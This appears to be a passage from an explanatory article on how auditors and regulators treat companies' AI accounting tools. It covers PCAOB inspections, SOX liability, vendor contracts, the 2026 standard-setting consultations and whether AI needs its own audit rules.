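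The inspection findings accountants have discussed mostly concern auditors' own AI tools. In an article for CalCPA, California's society of accountants, Svetlana Gadzhieva reports that recent PCAOB inspections found problems in audits that used AI to pick out unusual journal entries. The audit firms had not documented how they calibrated the tool, what data it used or how they evaluated its false alarms. She doesn't identify the firms or the inspection reports, so the scale of the problem is unclear. She says the missing documentation is a deficiency even when the AI's output was correct. The pump manufacturer's auditor has to treat the missing log the same way.

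IAASB, the international standard setter, reports similar complaints from regulators in its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025). The regulators find that auditors who use technology in a test don't consistently consider whether the data are relevant and reliable, determine whether the test operates as designed, or determine whether the results serve the test's purpose.

The SEC has brought several cases over "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI can do. In March 2024 two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors about how much human help its AI needed to take drive-through orders. None of these cases involved AI used to keep a company's books.

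Private lawsuits follow the same pattern. Gadzhieva's second article for CalCPA cites the consultancy NERA, which counted 17 securities class actions with AI-related claims in 2025, or 8% of new filings. Most allege AI washing. She describes claims that an auditor failed to evaluate AI-generated evidence as an emerging risk. That is plausible, but it is based more on legal theory than on a record of successful suits.

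### Who answers for an AI error

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, as far as they know, each quarterly and annual report contains no materially false statements, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. They must also tell the auditor and the audit committee about significant deficiencies and material weaknesses. An executive who willfully certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the legal requirements faces up to 20 years in prison.

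What the executives knew therefore matters. A finance chief who honestly overlooked an AI error hasn't committed that crime, but one who learned in November that the log was missing, told nobody and certified the controls in February would be in a much worse position. It wouldn't help either of them to argue that, because software made the entries, the controls were someone else's job.

Since late 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover excess bonuses from executives after certain accounting corrections, even if the executives were not at fault. If the pump manufacturer's chief executive earns a bonus of 2% of its $20 million pretax profit, she receives $400,000. If the company then corrected an AI error that had inflated that profit by $1.5 million, she would have to return $30,000.

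The directors on the **audit committee** hire, pay and oversee the auditor. They have to act on what they learn, though they don't certify the accounts or need to know how the matching tool works. AS 2201 treats ineffective oversight by the committee as a sign of a material weakness. If the auditor had warned the committee in June that the log was unreliable and the minutes showed no follow-up, she would have to consider that too.

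**The vendor.** What a vendor owes the company depends mostly on their contract. If the vendor promised to keep logs for a year and deleted them after a month, the manufacturer could claim damages. But software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, for example at one year's fees. Under such a cap, a manufacturer that pays $60,000 a year for the tool could recover at most $60,000, even if the extra audit work and legal advice cost $500,000. Management remains responsible for the accounts and the controls even when it hires a vendor to do the accounting work.

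The auditor is responsible for her own work and her opinion. Audit opinions give reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. If she tested the quarter properly and still missed an unusual error, she may have done nothing wrong. If she accepted the finance chief's word that the tool was accurate, regulators could discipline her, and investors might sue her firm.

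The auditor can't shift this responsibility to the maker of her own AI tool. Gadzhieva writes that an auditor who relies on a tool's output without verifying it bears the professional responsibility. She adds that the defense "I relied on the software" has failed consistently, though she cites no cases. She also claims that vendors' contracts universally disclaim liability. That is probably too strong, since large audit firms can negotiate, but a contract with a vendor wouldn't change what the auditor owes to investors.

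US regulators have taken the same position in general terms. In November 2025, PCAOB board members called for a "human-in-the-lead" model and described accountability as non-negotiable, King & Spalding report. A month later, the acting chair, George Botic, warned that AI could erode core qualities of an effective auditor, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI* (2025). His successor, Jim Logothetis, sounds more optimistic. He thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job but will make accounting stronger, Hood reported in September 2026 in *PCAOB's Logothetis*.

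Gadzhieva notes that the SEC's Division of Examinations named AI a priority for the third year in a row in its fiscal 2026 plans. The division examines investment advisers, brokers and similar firms, so its plans have little direct bearing on how a pump manufacturer keeps its books.

### The PCAOB's 2026 consultation

The PCAOB asked the public twice in 2026 what it should work on. Its first request, on March 31, concerned its strategy for 2026 to 2030 and drew 71 letters. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback* lists clear guidance on technology and AI as one of five general themes. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of letters named AI and private equity's growing stake in accounting firms as top priorities.

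The second request, on June 23, was for comments on auditing standards. The PCAOB (2026) had never before sought comments on its standard-setting agenda. It received 35 letters, including ones from the four largest audit firms.

Companies also complain about how auditors treat technology. In Financial Executives International's *CCR Responds to the PCAOB's Request for Comment* (2026), a committee of about 50 chief accounting officers and controllers at large public companies says it wants the PCAOB to revive its technology working group and have it evaluate whether the standards still suit developments such as probabilistic AI.

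They also ask for guidance on which IT systems an auditor has to test. Under AS 2201, the auditor starts from the financial statements, identifies the accounts that matter, and works down to the controls and systems behind them. The committee reports that companies already find this hard to apply and expects AI to make it harder, because there will be more systems and they will be more complex. If an AI agent reads the pump manufacturer's email, contracts and warehouse records, the auditor might have to test all three systems. Companies have an interest in narrow guidance, since each extra system costs them money, but auditors would also benefit from clear guidance.

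The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) recommends continued research on data and technology. For new or revised standards, it prioritizes fraud and other illegal acts, auditor independence, and doubts about a company's survival.

As of November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists five standard-setting projects. None is specifically about AI, although the fraud project may address how technology affects an auditor's work. Technology remains a research topic. The staff also plans guidance on how a company's use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting affects the audit, and on auditors' own use of it. The PCAOB doesn't define the term there, but it seems to mean AI in general.

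The PCAOB's staff is also considering guidance that could matter for AI without mentioning it. Auditors keep a running total of the errors they find but may leave out those that are clearly trivial, and the guidance would address where to set that threshold. A threshold of $5,000 per error works well for a clerk's occasional slips, but it would be dangerous for a tool that repeats one small error on thousands of freight bills, unless the auditor adds the errors together.

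### Whether AI needs its own auditing rules

The missing log is a fair test of the claim that existing standards are enough. None of the standards mentions generative AI, but the auditor was able to reach both opinions by following them. They required her to look for other controls, test more entries, and judge the severity of the failure by the misstatements it could have allowed. The IAASB prefers principles because technology changes quickly, and that reason applies here too.

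According to Gadzhieva, audit firms largely believe that existing standards don't prevent them from using AI, but the PCAOB hasn't formally confirmed this. There is also no safe harbor rule to protect firms that follow certain steps. The firms' view is about their own tools and doesn't settle how they should audit a client's AI.

Critics can reply that the standards set out which questions an auditor should ask but not when an answer is good enough. For example, an auditor might classify the missing log as a significant deficiency, and an inspector might decide a year later that it was a material weakness. The case for more specific rules differs for error rates, records and explanations.

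A fixed limit on error rates would work badly. A 1% rate could mean $180,000 of errors a year at the maintenance company, well below its performance materiality, but errors of almost twice materiality at the pump manufacturer. Requiring auditors to compare a measured error rate with the amount of error they can accept would be more useful. General standards already suggest this comparison, but an example with numbers would make it harder for an auditor to skip the measurement.

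The case for a rule on records is stronger, because a company usually can't recreate a log after the fact. US law already requires public companies to keep books and records in reasonable detail, but it doesn't list model versions or prompts. Congress or the SEC would have to require companies to keep AI records, because the PCAOB regulates auditors, not the companies they audit. The PCAOB could still explain how auditors should grade missing AI records, which would give companies a good reason to keep them.

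Auditors' own records raise a similar problem. The IAASB's catalog includes the questions of whether auditors must keep the data they put into a technology-based test, and whether they must document every change to its settings or only the final version. Documenting only the final version could mislead an inspector, because an auditor might try ten settings and keep the one that flags the fewest entries.

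The catalog includes the question of whether auditors must always understand the logic of their own tools, or whether evaluating the usefulness of the output is sometimes enough. The same question arises for a company's AI. An explanation matters little when the AI matches a payment that bank records can confirm, but much more when it values an unproven patent. A single explainability rule would therefore be too strict for payment matching or too weak for patent valuation.

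The IAASB gives high priority to clarifying how auditors respond to risks from companies' technology, which it took up in the project that led to its proposed ISA 500. It gives only medium priority to AI at outside service providers, and its 2024–2027 work plan doesn't include revising the standard on those providers. That could leave a gap, because many companies will get their accounting AI from a vendor. In the US, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is considering guidance on generative AI and AI agents, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

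### Whether auditors hold AI to a stricter standard than people

Some accountants see a double standard in the demands on AI. Rapps (2026) uses that phrase in *How skepticism toward AI may improve audit quality*, but suggests that the profession's skepticism could make the whole audit process more transparent.

A company might reasonably ask why its AI tool needs a log of every prompt when the clerk it replaced left only initials. Auditors don't ask clerks to record every thought behind a match, and they often test clerks' work with small samples. Gadzhieva describes a related fear about auditors' own tools. A PCAOB board member warned that inspectors might make firms "turn over every rock" in their AI documentation, which could make an AI-assisted test more expensive to defend than a manual sample.

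But some of the extra demands only replace information that auditors get about people in other ways. The clerk who matched payments in October is usually still doing the job in December, and the auditor can ask her what she did with the "less freight" payment. A model may have changed between the two months, and its later explanation may not describe how it found the match. A record of the version and prompt gives the auditor roughly the same information as knowing a clerk's name and talking to her. A tool's misunderstanding can also affect far more entries than a clerk's.

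Other demands are stricter for AI than for clerks. If a company has to explain each match its AI makes, even when the auditor can check the match against a bank statement, it has to do something no clerk ever did. Auditors could drop that demand and lose little, but they would lose much more without the version record, because they need it to tell which months a test covers. The auditor would also have had a control failure to grade if clerks had matched the pump manufacturer's payments from October to December and the company couldn't say who they were or whether anyone had checked their work.
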